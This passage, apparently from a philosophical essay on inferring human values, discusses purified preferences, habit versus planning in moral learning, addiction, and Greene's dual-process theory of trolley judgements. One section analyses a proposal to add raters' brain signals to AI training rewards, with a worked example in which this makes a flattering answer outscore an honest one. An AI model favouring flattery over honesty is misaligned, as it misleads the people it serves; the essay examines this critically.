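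This is a good objection to removing the six cake days on the grounds that Nadia "really" prefers fruit. It is weaker against removing the nine days when the sign hid the fruit, because an economist can see that she lacked a fact without assuming there is a rational agent inside her. It is also weak against Bernheim and Rangel's rule before any choices are removed, since the rule ranks options by what people choose and isn't meant to uncover a hidden preference.

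The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned whether the objection applies to everyone it targets. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman himself doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticised. They also disagree with him about policy, and would rather make it easier for people to choose than try to satisfy people's purified preferences. That would avoid having to decide what Nadia really wants, but somebody would still have to decide whether to put the fruit or the cake first.

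Another defence distinguishes *procedural* rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that purification needs only the structural kind. An economist could then treat consistency as a standard for Nadia's preferences without assuming that a consistent agent already exists inside her.

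That removes the implausible psychology, but consistency doesn't determine the answer, because Nadia would be consistent whether she always preferred fruit or always preferred cake. We could choose the ranking that fits better with her other aims, such as lowering her blood pressure. That aim would be a good reason to favour fruit if she values her health more than the pleasure of cake, but how much she values each is part of what we wanted to find out.

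### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that connections between a person's aims can help us much more in working out what they value. He argues that many values are *instrumental*, meaning that a person holds them because they serve other values, so we can predict values that we have never seen anyone act on. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

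His main example is Miriam, who wants a vaccination because she doesn't want flu. The value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus its expected effect on the other outcomes she cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and staying well a value of 0, and believes that vaccination lowers her risk of flu from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Her expected loss from flu falls from 1 to 0.2, so the impact of vaccination is 0.8. If the injection itself has a value of −0.3, vaccination is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 to her, and she should have it. An observer could predict her choice from her fear of flu, or infer the fear from seeing her in the vaccination queue.

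The same reasoning can expose mistakes. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we already know that he hates anchovies, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, if Martin gives blood, volunteers at a shelter and teaches his children to help strangers, it is more plausible that walking past the man on the stairs was a lapse. This reasoning resembles how people judge their friends, and it uses far more evidence than a single choice.

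The theorem still applies to it, however, because it assumes a planner. De Font-Reaulx openly relies on an "instrumental rationality assumption": people act, and form further values, in ways that serve their aims as they understand them. Without this assumption, we could reverse every number in Miriam's case. Flu would be worth 10, the injection 0.3 and vaccination 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. If her planner always picked the lower number, she would still get vaccinated. Her values would support one another as before, so their coherence can't show that she wants to stay well.

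De Font-Reaulx was mainly addressing a different problem, which is how to predict the many values that people never get a chance to show. If we accept his assumption, his method can derive many values from a few, so we need fewer normative assumptions than if we had to classify each tendency separately. He leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks that smoking is harmless and would otherwise stop.

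The method works for Ruth only to the extent that her loyalty is instrumental. If she is protecting Paul because she expects him to turn himself in tomorrow, the value of her silence depends on a belief that could be false. But de Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's remark that a man who hates pain can give no further reason for hating it, and some people value loyalty to a friend in the same way. If Ruth values both loyalty and the cyclist's safety for their own sake, we may be able to tell from her other values that the two conflict, but not which one led to her mistake.

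## Which motivational systems in the brain hold a person's values

Martin's behaviour on the two mornings at the station fitted five accounts of what he values, and we couldn't tell which was right by watching him for longer. But the theorem about planners and rewards covers only behaviour, so a neuroscientist who could observe how his brain makes decisions might be able to rule some of them out.

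The brain has several systems that move people to act, and they often favour different actions. Four of them are candidates for holding a person's values.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | How it can conflict with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate drives | Hunger, pain, a baby's cry | An urge to approach, avoid or look after something | A nurse recoils from a wound that she has decided to clean |
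| Learned reward values | How well or badly an action turned out before | A value for that action in that situation | A man who has moved house turns towards his old street, although he means to drive to the new one |
| Planning | Beliefs about what leads to what, and a value for each outcome | The action with the best expected result | A traveller works out that lying about her luggage would save money, but she believes in honesty |
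| Ideals | Concepts such as honesty or justice, mostly learned from other people | A judgement about what one should do | A man who opposes factory farming still orders the chicken |

Planning takes in more information than the brain's other motivational systems, but it can't supply a person's values by itself. Ruth can work out that calling the police will probably lead to a trial, but she can't choose until she also cares how the trial and the friendship turn out. That concern has to come from her drives, her past rewards or her ideals, so we can't find her values by looking only at her planning.

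### Habit and planning

Researchers call habit-like learning *model-free* because it works without a model of what leads to what, and they call planning *model-based*. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with the journey home from work. If a road is closed, someone who plans can work out another route from what she knows of the town, while someone with only habit-like learning would have to try the other roads to find out how good they were.

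Habit-like learning follows a simple rule, which Qu, Bénistant and Dreher (2021), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms engaged in moral choices and moral learning*, apply to moral cases:

new value = old value + learning rate × surprise

The surprise is the outcome minus the old value. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience changes the value.

Suppose a small girl, Ana, pushes other children off the swing. Pushing starts with a value of 2, because it gets her the swing. Then a child screams and a teacher shouts at her, an outcome worth −8. The surprise is −8 − 2 = −10, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the new value is 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3. If the same thing happens twice more, the value falls to −5.5 and then to −6.75.

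Years later Ana takes up judo. She knows that throwing a partner onto a mat does no harm, so if she relied on planning alone she would start at once. But unless she has learned a separate value for the judo mat, pushing people still has a learned value of −6.75. If every throw goes well, with an outcome of 2, that value rises to about −2.4 after the first throw, −0.2 after the second and 0.9 after the third, so she may hesitate before each of those three throws. Habit-like learning is quick to use because it stores only a number, but it is slow to correct because the number doesn't record why pushing was bad.

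### Why pretend violence is unpleasant

In 2012 Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked people to pretend to carry out violent acts, such as shooting someone with a fake gun. Many found it distressing. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so the expected outcome can't explain their distress. Cushman proposes that punishment and other people's pain gradually give an action such as hitting a negative value of its own, which the action keeps even when it is harmless.

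The neuroscientist Molly Crockett applied the same distinction to trolley cases in *Models of morality* (2013). She added a third system, called *Pavlovian*, which makes people approach when they expect something good and hold back when they expect something bad. These reactions are innate, although people learn what to expect. On her account, each system gives every action a value, and the sum of the three values determines how likely a person is to choose that action.

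Crockett used this to explain why people object more to pushing a man off the footbridge than to flipping a switch that drops him through a trapdoor, although his body stops the trolley either way. Planning gives both actions the same value. But most people learned as children that pushing others ends badly, and they learned nothing similar about switches. Physical contact also makes them expect screams and gore, which strengthens the urge to hold back. The following table uses invented numbers and gives doing nothing a value of 0.

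| Action | Planning | Habit-like learning | Innate reaction | Total | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | +4 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 27% |
| Open the trapdoor | +4 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 88% |

If we treated the innate reaction to pushing as interference and left it out, pushing would also total +2, and this person would probably push. The table shows how much each system contributes, but not which contributions reflect her values.

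Crockett also offers a rival to the principle of double effect, which Mikhail used to explain why people judge harm as a means more severely than harm as a side effect. When people plan, they follow branches of possible consequences and tend to cut a branch short when it reaches something horrible. When Oscar throws his switch, the man's death is on a separate branch from the rescue of the five, so the rescue keeps its full weight. In Ned's case, the train has to hit the man for the five to escape, so the rescue comes after his death on the same branch and loses weight too. Suppose each life counts for 1 and a shortened branch keeps half its weight. Oscar's act is then worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and Ned's is worth 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

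Mikhail's and Crockett's accounts predict similar verdicts but would lead us to classify them differently. Mikhail would say that a person who condemns Ned has applied a principle she holds, while Crockett would say that she has reflexively avoided considering some of the consequences, as people do even when this loses them something they want. Research on how people decide could help settle which account is right. For example, Crockett's would be much more plausible if the people who cut their planning short in a game about money were also the ones who condemned Ned and excused Oscar. So far her evidence is indirect. Enhancing the brain chemical serotonin, which researchers link with expecting bad outcomes, makes people more reluctant to harm one person to save several, and so does stress. Her account predicts both effects, but other accounts could too.

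### Learning not to hurt a stranger

Lockwood and colleagues tested whether people rely more on habit-like learning when somebody else will suffer for their mistakes. They analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people. In each round, a person chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to a particular coloured zone, but about 30 per cent of the time it led to the other picture's usual zone. She then made a second choice, which either caused or avoided a painful electric shock. The shocks were meant for her in some blocks of rounds and for a stranger in others, and the researchers delivered a tenth of them at the end.

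The unusual rounds distinguish habit from planning. Suppose a picture leads to its less likely zone, and the person gets a shock. A person using habit-like learning avoids that picture next time because it ended in pain, while a person who plans chooses it again because it usually leads away from the zone where the shock occurred.

People used a mixture of planning and habit-like learning. On a scale from 0 (pure habit-like learning) to 1 (pure planning), they averaged 0.55 when protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger. The difference arose mainly because they changed their choice more often after causing the stranger pain, whichever zone they had reached, so they probably didn't just care less about the stranger's shocks.

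The difference is modest, but it makes it harder to treat habit-like learning as noise in a person's morality. Someone who won't repeat a choice that hurt a stranger, even when the harm was a fluke, could be reasoning badly or showing special care. Planning brought no better results in this version of the task, so we can't judge her choice worse by its results either.

Experience can also change what people do more than it changes what they think is right. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) reports experiments in which people learned how their moral decisions turned out. They came to rely more on whichever approach had led to good results, whether weighing costs and benefits or following rules. The effect on their moral judgements was weaker, and it was not significant in the second experiment. If their choices and judgements differed,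 a record of their learned reward values would describe their conduct better than it would describe their moral opinions.

### Wanting without liking

Addiction is a hard case for any attempt to identify a person's values from her strongest motives. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe how they came to reject the view that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuits, produces pleasure. Most researchers had held that view for years. It implied that people pursue a drug because they enjoy it, and that a strong motive at least points to something they like.

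Kent Berridge studied rats' faces to find out what they enjoyed. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. He and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in part of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. They could also learn to dislike the taste, so their expressions still reflected how much they liked it. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing more signs of liking it.

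Suppressing dopamine in people also reduces how much they say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, yet patients rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about such rewards.

Robinson and Berridge therefore concluded that dopamine produces a kind of wanting, not pleasure. They write it as "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from ordinary desire. As *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains, ordinary wanting has a definite goal, such as a holiday in Greece, whereas "wanting" is a craving that depends more on cues, such as the smell of cigarette smoke. Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact to the drug and its cues, sometimes for years. The "wanting" then grows while the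 liking stays the same or fades. "Wanting" also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, but begin to crave a cigarette as landing approaches.

In one experiment, cocaine users could press two buttons for injections. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or any detectable effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An economist who inferred preferences from choices would conclude that they preferred the cocaine button, although a researcher who asked them would conclude that they had no preference.

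### Is a craving a value?

Robinson and Berridge are assessing their own theory, and other researchers explain addiction differently. Each explanation implies something different about whether a woman who takes heroin is acting on her values.

If she takes the drug to escape withdrawal, she is pursuing relief, which nearly everyone values, and the drug is a means to it. If she takes it out of habit, she may have no aim at that moment. Robinson and Berridge illustrate this with an old story about a smoker who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid a cigarette when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking one. If she takes it because of "wanting", she has a powerful aim, but it may no longer have much to do with pleasure, relief or anything she thinks worthwhile.

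Withdrawal can't explain every case, because people relapse months after it has ended. Habit explains the behaviour of the smoker with the apple well, but it is a poor explanation for someone who has to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate with him, often in a new way each day. Several causes can also act together. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to avoid withdrawal, and that damaged self-control makes urges harder to resist. They don't claim that everyone who uses drugs has an over-reactive dopamine system, and they report that only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted. Knowing which of these processes moves a particular person would tell us much more about her aims than knowing which days she took the drug.

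If the answer is "wanting", the craving doesn't seem to be one of her values. She may expect little pleasure from the drug and sincerely want to give it up. So the strength of a motive doesn't make it a value.

People can value things they don't enjoy, so we can't equate their values with what they like. A father who gets up at four in the morning to comfort his baby may enjoy nothing about it, and people leave money to causes whose success they will never see. Nor can we discard everything the dopamine system contributes, since the rats without dopamine pursued nothing, and the father probably needs the same system to get out of bed. A craving and a parent's devotion may therefore share much of their machinery, and we need some other reason to call one of them a value and the other an intrusion. An obvious reason is that the woman disapproves of her craving, but then we are using her approval,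 rather than the difference between wanting and liking, to decide what she values.

### Mammals, words and survival

Some authors look for values in what humans share with other animals. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) considers what an AI system should assume about people before it begins to learn from them. It divides human values into three parts: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. The mammalian part relies on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) lists his seven emotional systems as play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care.

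This is a plausible account of the drives behind Ruth's values. Care could explain both her recoil at the cyclist's broken hip and her attachment to Paul, and panic or grief could explain her dread of losing him. But the same drives can support very different moralities. Care for one's family can lead a person to nurse the sick or to take revenge on a neighbour. Sarma and Hay accept this, since they deny that mammalian values are the same as human values. The evidence also needs more checking. Sarma and colleagues say that a key obstacle to their programme is doubt about whether findings in biology and psychology can be reproduced.

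Sarma and Hay suggest one way that looking beneath people's stated preferences could help. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, they seem stuck, but if the first really wants spices and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant would suit them both. Similarly, Ruth may discover that what she can't bear is abandoning Paul, and that she could go to the police station with him. This better description would remove part of the conflict, though it wouldn't help if Paul refused to go.

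A more speculative hypothesis is that most human values are held in concepts people learn through language. Hunger and cold give people clear direction, but they offer little guidance to a well-fed person choosing a career or a political cause. She relies instead on ideas such as honesty and justice, which she learned from the people around her. Praise and blame attach good and bad feelings to these ideas, and the feelings spread to other ideas she often hears mentioned with them. This could explain why people who share one political opinion tend to share several others that are logically unrelated to it.

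The hypothesis goes well beyond the evidence and is probably wrong in many details. But it helps explain how people can change their values after reading a book, which a list of drives does not. Evidence from childhood brain damage suggests that learning moral words isn't enough, because something also has to connect them with feeling and action. People with early damage to the vmPFC presumably heard much the same moral talk as other children, yet many grew up more willing to hurt others for their own benefit. The hypothesis allows for such a connection, but then a person's values depend on it as well as on her concepts. The hypothesis also raises a problem about which values should have authority. If repetition can attach good feelings to an idea, a slogan could change someone's values in much the same way as a sound argument, and her brain might hold both results in the same form.

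In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen gives an evolutionary account that starts from an animal spitting out a bitter berry. The animal's sense of taste rejects the berry before the poison can kill it, so taste does in advance what natural selection would otherwise have done. Heylighen calls such mechanisms *vicarious selectors*, a term he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Later selectors build on earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn, and a more advanced animal can imagine the pain and avoid the bush. Humans add beliefs, concepts and social norms. Heylighen argues that the brain never combines all of these into a single score, and that people settle conflicts between them through something like an inner discussion.

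This account explains why a person can have several systems of valuation without any of them being a malfunction. It also suggests a definition of error, because selectors are proxies for fitness and sometimes fail, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that is poisonous. But few people would accept fitness as the standard for their own values. By that standard, Ruth's loyalty would be correct if it helped her to survive and have children. Heylighen defines values more broadly as systematic preferences, but by that definition a woman who takes heroin at every opportunity values heroin. We could count only the preferences that win the inner discussion, but Ruth's discussion took place at the end of a long shift, when some of her concerns may have received very little attention.

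### Rewarding an AI with a brain signal

A proposal from January 2026 would make the choice between these systems a practical one. Developers often train AI models by asking people to rate the models' answers and then making highly rated answers more likely. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests recording the raters' brain activity as well. He argues that behaviour is only a filtered product of the brain, so brain data could reveal values, hesitations and motives that the ratings leave out. In simplified form, the training would reward each answer with

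rating + α × brain signal − penalty for drifting too far from the original model

where α sets how much the brain signal counts. The signal might come from the vmPFC, which responds to many kinds of value, or from the ventral striatum.

Suppose a rater compares an honest answer with a flattering one, and the penalty is the same for both. She rates the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, but her brain signals are 0.2 and 0.9. If α is 0.5, the honest answer scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05, so adding the brain signal reverses her ranking. She may like flattery more than she admits. Or the signal may have recorded a temptation that she noticed and, on reflection, decided mattered less than honesty, in which case her rating expressed her value.

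Donoso considers it an advantage that some valuation signals are automatic, because this gives them "a degree of objectivity and immediacy". The signals may well be objective records of brain activity, but the urge that led the cocaine users to the low-dose button was automatic too, and recording it more accurately wouldn't make it a better guide to what they valued. Donoso also proposes measuring self-control, which might show when a rater is resisting an impulse, but developers would still have to decide whether to reward the impulse or the resistance. His paper is theoretical and doesn't test these proposals, and he acknowledges that inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is not straightforward.

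### What the structure of the brain can exclude

Evidence from the brain could rule out some of the five accounts of Martin. In one, he follows a fixed rule and ignores the value of stopping and of walking on. That account is wrong if his brain responds to how ill the man on the stairs looks and how late the train is, and his choice depends on comparing the two. In another, he is a perfect maximiser who wants to walk on when he is late. If hurry stopped him from noticing that the man was ill, we would have no need to suppose that he wanted to walk on.

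The accounts with reversed aims are harder to exclude. Suppose the perfect minimiser's brain worked out how good each option was and then picked the worst in a separate step. Researchers could look for that step and reject this version if they didn't find it. But someone could keep the description of Martin's brain the same and insist that the signal we call value measures how much he *dislikes* each option. No scan could refute this claim, because it only changes the sign of the numbers.

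The way the signal is connected to the rest of Martin's life counts against her view. Suppose it also rises when he is hungry and sits down to eat, when he sees his friends and when a pain stops, and that he tends to repeat whatever made it rise. She would have to say that he dislikes food, friends and relief from pain, and that he learns to do more of what he dislikes. To reject this, we need to assume that people don't generally seek and repeat what is bad for them by their own standards. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but almost everyone would accept it. Knowledge of the brain therefore lets us conclude much more from a weak assumption than we could from behaviour alone.

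It doesn't give us an equally uncontroversial way to choose between systems that are all working normally. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) proposes that the brain values things differently when a person is choosing a goal and when she is pursuing one. While choosing, she weighs costs and benefits carefully. Once she has started, progress towards the goal dominates, which the paper uses to explain why people spend hours playing solitaire. This account is a computational model supported partly by everyday anecdotes, so it may be wrong. If it is right, Martin could give a stranger's needs great weight at breakfast and very little once he is rushing for his train.

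To pick out the hurried helper, we assumed that being late didn't change what Martin valued. But on this model, being late does change something that deserves to be called his valuation. Because he considers more at breakfast, we could say that he shows his values then and that the rush distorts them. Someone else could accept the same model in every detail and answer that people find out what they care about only when they have something to lose.

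Always trusting planning over habit would not solve the problem either, because the two systems train each other. Crockett points out that people can change an action's habit-like value by imagining its consequences, so a reluctance that now feels automatic may result from earlier thought. Ruth's attachment to Paul probably comes largely from fifteen years of rewarding experience, and Ana learned in the same way not to hurt people. A rule that discarded Ruth's attachment as a mere product of habit would therefore discard Ana's reluctance to hurt people too.

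## Can the brain process behind a judgement discredit it?

Suppose an experiment showed that witnesses tend to protect a friend if they read a police appeal, but name him if they hear it on the radio. Ruth, who read the appeal, would probably think again about Paul, because she would learn that her judgement depended on something she considers irrelevant. She wouldn't need to know whether habit or planning had produced the judgement.

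Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have used this kind of reasoning against a large class of moral judgements, including most people's refusal to push the man off the footbridge. They began from Greene's *dual-process theory*, according to which automatic emotional responses drive deontological judgements, controlled reasoning drives utilitarian ones, and the two compete when they favour different answers. In this account, most people judge throwing a switch by the number of lives saved because the act causes little alarm, while pushing somebody causes an emotional response that usually overrides such reasoning.

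### The 2001 and 2004 scans

Greene and his colleagues drew two predictions from the theory. Dilemmas like the footbridge case should produce more activity in brain regions associated with emotion, and dilemmas like the switch case more activity in regions associated with reasoning. People who approve of pushing the man should also take longer to answer than people who don't, because they have to override their emotional response.

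One pair of stories would have given too noisy a signal, so the researchers used about 60 stories and needed a rule for sorting them. The philosopher Selim Berker describes and criticises the rule in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). A dilemma was *personal* if the proposed action would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm didn't come merely from deflecting an existing threat onto them. Greene summarised this as "me hurt you". All other moral dilemmas were *impersonal*.

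| Study | Volunteers | Personal dilemmas | Impersonal dilemmas | Non-moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, first experiment | 9 | 14 | 19 | 20 |
| 2001, second experiment | 9 | 22 | 19 | 20 |
| 2004 | 32, analysed together with the 9 above | 22 | 18 | 20 |

Volunteers had at most 46 seconds to read each dilemma on three screens and press a button to say whether the action was "appropriate". In one of the non-moral dilemmas, they judged whether a farm worker should steer his machine towards twenty bushels of turnips instead of ten.

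The results seemed to fit both predictions. According to *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the superior temporal sulcus, which researchers had linked with emotion. In the larger 2004 study, they also produced more activity in the amygdala. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in the dlPFC and the parietal lobe. Volunteers who approved of a personal harm took 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 seconds for those who rejected one. In the hardest personal dilemmas of the 2004 study, more activity in the dlPFC was also associated with more utilitarian answers.

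### Which findings lasted?

The difference in response times turned out to come from the choice of stories. In one personal dilemma, an architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building. Almost everyone says no at once, which lowers the average time for disapproval.

Suppose ten people answer each of two dilemmas. In the footbridge case, five approve and five disapprove, and all of them take 7 seconds. All ten reject the architect's plan in 4 seconds. The average time for approval is then 7 seconds, and the average for disapproval is

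(5 × 7 + 10 × 4) / 15 = 5 seconds

The averages differ by two seconds, although the people who approved of pushing were no slower than those who didn't. In a 2009 reanalysis, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues removed such easy cases from the real data and found no reliable difference. Greene (2009) accepted in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that they had "convincingly overturned" his interpretation. By then he had better evidence from a 2008 experiment, in which a distracting task slowed people's utilitarian answers to hard personal dilemmas but not their deontological ones. Berker notes that the distraction didn't make utilitarian answers less common, although the theory suggests it should.

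The rule for sorting dilemmas into personal and impersonal also failed. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a revolving tray in a trolley's path. Someone can save them by pushing the tray round, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, which is the utilitarian answer, yet the case meets every condition for a personal dilemma. Greene has since called the rule "clearly wrong". Berker also reports that when five moral philosophers classified 41 of the original dilemmas, a majority of the five found a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option in only 15.

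Even the brain activity is now interpreted differently. In the 2004 study, activity in the posterior cingulate was associated with *utilitarian* answers, so emotion probably contributes to both kinds of judgement. Greene has also reinterpreted the response to personal dilemmas. Much of the network involved is active whenever people imagine something that isn't in front of them, such as the past or another person's thoughts, and he suggests that personal dilemmas make "especially gripping mental television". Visual imagery may still affect the judgement, since people gave more utilitarian answers when he and Elinor Amit disrupted it.

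Greene once suspected that an innate module for personal harm set off the alarm. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017), he instead attributes the alarm mostly to general learning, the habit-like kind that makes pretend violence unpleasant.

A good deal of evidence still supports the theory. People with vmPFC damage or frontotemporal dementia, a disease that blunts emotion, approve of pushing more often than others do. Healthy people approved more often after a comedy clip than after a dull documentary. But May and colleagues cite research with dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one. A simple example is lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Most people can see without hard reasoning that they may lie, and it takes more effort to conclude, as Immanuel Kant did, that they may not. So the theory is plausible for cases like the footbridge, but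 it is a poor guide to deontological judgement in general.

### The argument from irrelevant features

The fact that emotion produces the refusal to push the man doesn't make the refusal wrong. Many philosophers think that emotions help people notice what matters, and one would need a reason to think they are mistaken. Calling the emotion a rule of thumb doesn't discredit it either, because some rules of thumb are reliable. For example, adding up a number's digits is a quick way to find out whether it is divisible by 3, and it always works. Psychologists can show that other rules of thumb are unreliable because they know the right answers independently, but people disagree about the right answer in the footbridge case.

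Greene and Singer have a better argument, which Berker reconstructs roughly as follows:

1. The emotional process behind deontological judgements responds to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So this process responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological judgements, unlike utilitarian ones, deserve little weight.

Singer defends the second premise by asking why it should matter whether someone killed in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago. Greene (2010), in *A New Science of Morality, Part 2*, imagines someone phoning from the footbridge to ask whether he should drop the man onto the track. Nobody would say that it depends on whether he will use his hands or a switch.

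Both men accept that the second premise is a moral claim and that no experiment could establish it. Berker thinks this is a virtue of the argument, because it avoids deriving an "ought" from an "is". But he also thinks the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument. It would be just as good if we deleted the word "emotional" from the first premise, or if a single process produced both kinds of judgement. All that matters is which features of the world people respond to and whether those features are relevant, and Berker holds that we judge their relevance by moral reflection.

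He has two further objections. The second premise sounds obvious when "personal" means "up close", but "up close" doesn't correctly describe what separates the cases people accept from those they reject. Once someone finds the correct description, the feature it describes may not look irrelevant. For instance, starting a new threat to someone seems more important than standing near him.

The last step is also too quick. A deontologist can answer that the process behind utilitarian judgements *ignores* relevant features, such as the fact that a benefit to five people doesn't compensate a sixth for his death. Greene and Singer would reject that, but their disagreement with the deontologist would then be the old one between utilitarians and deontologists.

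### Greene's reply

Greene replied in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), which he circulated and described as work in progress. He agrees that his argument needs a moral premise but argues that the science still contributes to the conclusion. His example is research showing that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death-penalty cases. We need this research to conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, but we also need the premise that race ought not to affect them, which science doesn't supply.

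This is a good reply to the claim that experiments are irrelevant. Jurors may sincerely deny that race affects them, and moral reflection would not reveal that they are wrong. The argument is a weaker defence of brain scans, since researchers can discover the effect of race by comparing verdicts. Greene largely accepts this. He calls dual-process theory a psychological theory that could have strong support without any neuroscience, and thinks scans matter to ethics only indirectly, by helping to confirm it.

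Berker proposes a modest role for brain scans. If a brain region that people use to tell intentional from unintentional acts is active in one group of dilemmas but not in another, researchers could check whether the dilemmas differ in that respect. He compares this to a mathematician who suggests trying a particular theorem. Her suggestion may lead to a proof, but the proof's validity doesn't depend on her word.

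The two are therefore closer than the title of Berker's paper suggests. They agree that facts about the brain can't discredit a judgement without a moral premise, and they agree, or should, that experiments can reveal which features sway people's judgements. The remaining question is whether experiments have found a feature that is both morally irrelevant and important enough to undermine deontological judgements.

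### How much does physical force explain?

Greene's best candidate is *personal force*, which is present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that strikes the victim. In his 2010 talk, Greene reported that about 30 per cent of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, while about 60 per cent of another group approved of dropping him through a trapdoor.

To test whether people reject pushing because they doubt it would work, Greene and his colleagues asked participants in a 2009 study what they thought would really happen, and adjusted for the answers. This reduced the difference between the switch and footbridge ratings by only about a tenth. Berker argues that the researchers left obvious variations untested. People might object just as much to forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint or tricking him into stepping backwards. If so, muscular force would matter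 less than making him fall against his will, though the trapdoor case also involves that.

The effect also appears outside the United States. In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues published a replication of the 2009 experiments in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Personal force made people judge the killing more harshly in all three. The original study had also suggested that personal force matters more when the killer uses the victim as a means than when the death is a side effect. Bago and colleagues confirmed this in the Western cluster, but the evidence from the other two was inconclusive. The first premise of the argument therefore looks sound for personal force itself. Agreement between countries doesn't settle the second premise, because a shared response can still be mistaken.

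The argument addresses only about half of the gap in approval between the switch and the push. By Greene's rough figures, about 90 per cent of people approve of diverting the trolley with a switch, about 60 per cent approve of dropping the man through a trapdoor, and about 30 per cent approve of pushing him. If we decide that personal force is irrelevant, we have a reason to distrust the difference between the trapdoor and the push. The other 30 points separate using a man's body to stop the trolley from killing a man who happens to be on the side track.

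Many ethicists think it matters a great deal whether we use a person or harm him as a side effect. Greene doubts this because he thinks habit-like learning doesn't register side effects, so people feel less about harms that aren't a means to their goal. But a process could miss most side effects and still lead people to judge correctly that using a person is worse. To reject that judgement, we would have to decide whether using someone is worse than killing him as a side effect, and deontologists and utilitarians already disagree about that.

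### Do "utilitarian" answers come from concern for everyone?

The argument also depends on utilitarian judgements being more trustworthy than deontological ones. In 2015 Guy Kahane and colleagues reported four studies that cast doubt on this. People who approved of sacrificing one person to save several were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business and scored higher on psychopathic traits. They were also more sympathetic to egoism, gave less to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. Their answers didn't predict whether they thought people should help distant strangers or make sacrifices themselves, though a utilitarian would say yes to both.

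Paul Conway, Greene and colleagues replied in 2018 with seven studies. They pointed out that they call an answer utilitarian because it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motive. They also found that philosophers who consider themselves utilitarians gave more utilitarian answers than other philosophers. When they measured people's concern for saving lives separately from their objection to causing harm, they found that antisocial people objected less to causing harm but had no special concern for the greater good.

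A simple model shows how a callous person can look more utilitarian than a caring one. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues proposed it in 2017. In a case where acting breaks a rule but saves more people, the chance that someone approves of acting is

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Here C is the chance that the consequences determine her answer. If they don't, N is the chance that the rule does. If neither does, I is the chance that she prefers to do nothing. To estimate them, researchers also use cases in which acting does more harm than good, and cases in which a rule requires action.

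Suppose Clara has C = 0.3, N = 0.6 and I = 0.5 (all the numbers here are invented). She approves with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44. Victor cares less about consequences and hardly at all about the rule, with C = 0.2, N = 0.1 and I = 0.5. He approves with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.56. Victor gives the "utilitarian" answer more often than Clara, even though he cares less about consequences.

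When Gawronski and colleagues distracted people, the main effect was a stronger preference for doing nothing. This fits poorly with dual-process theory, which implies that distraction should make people less sensitive to consequences.

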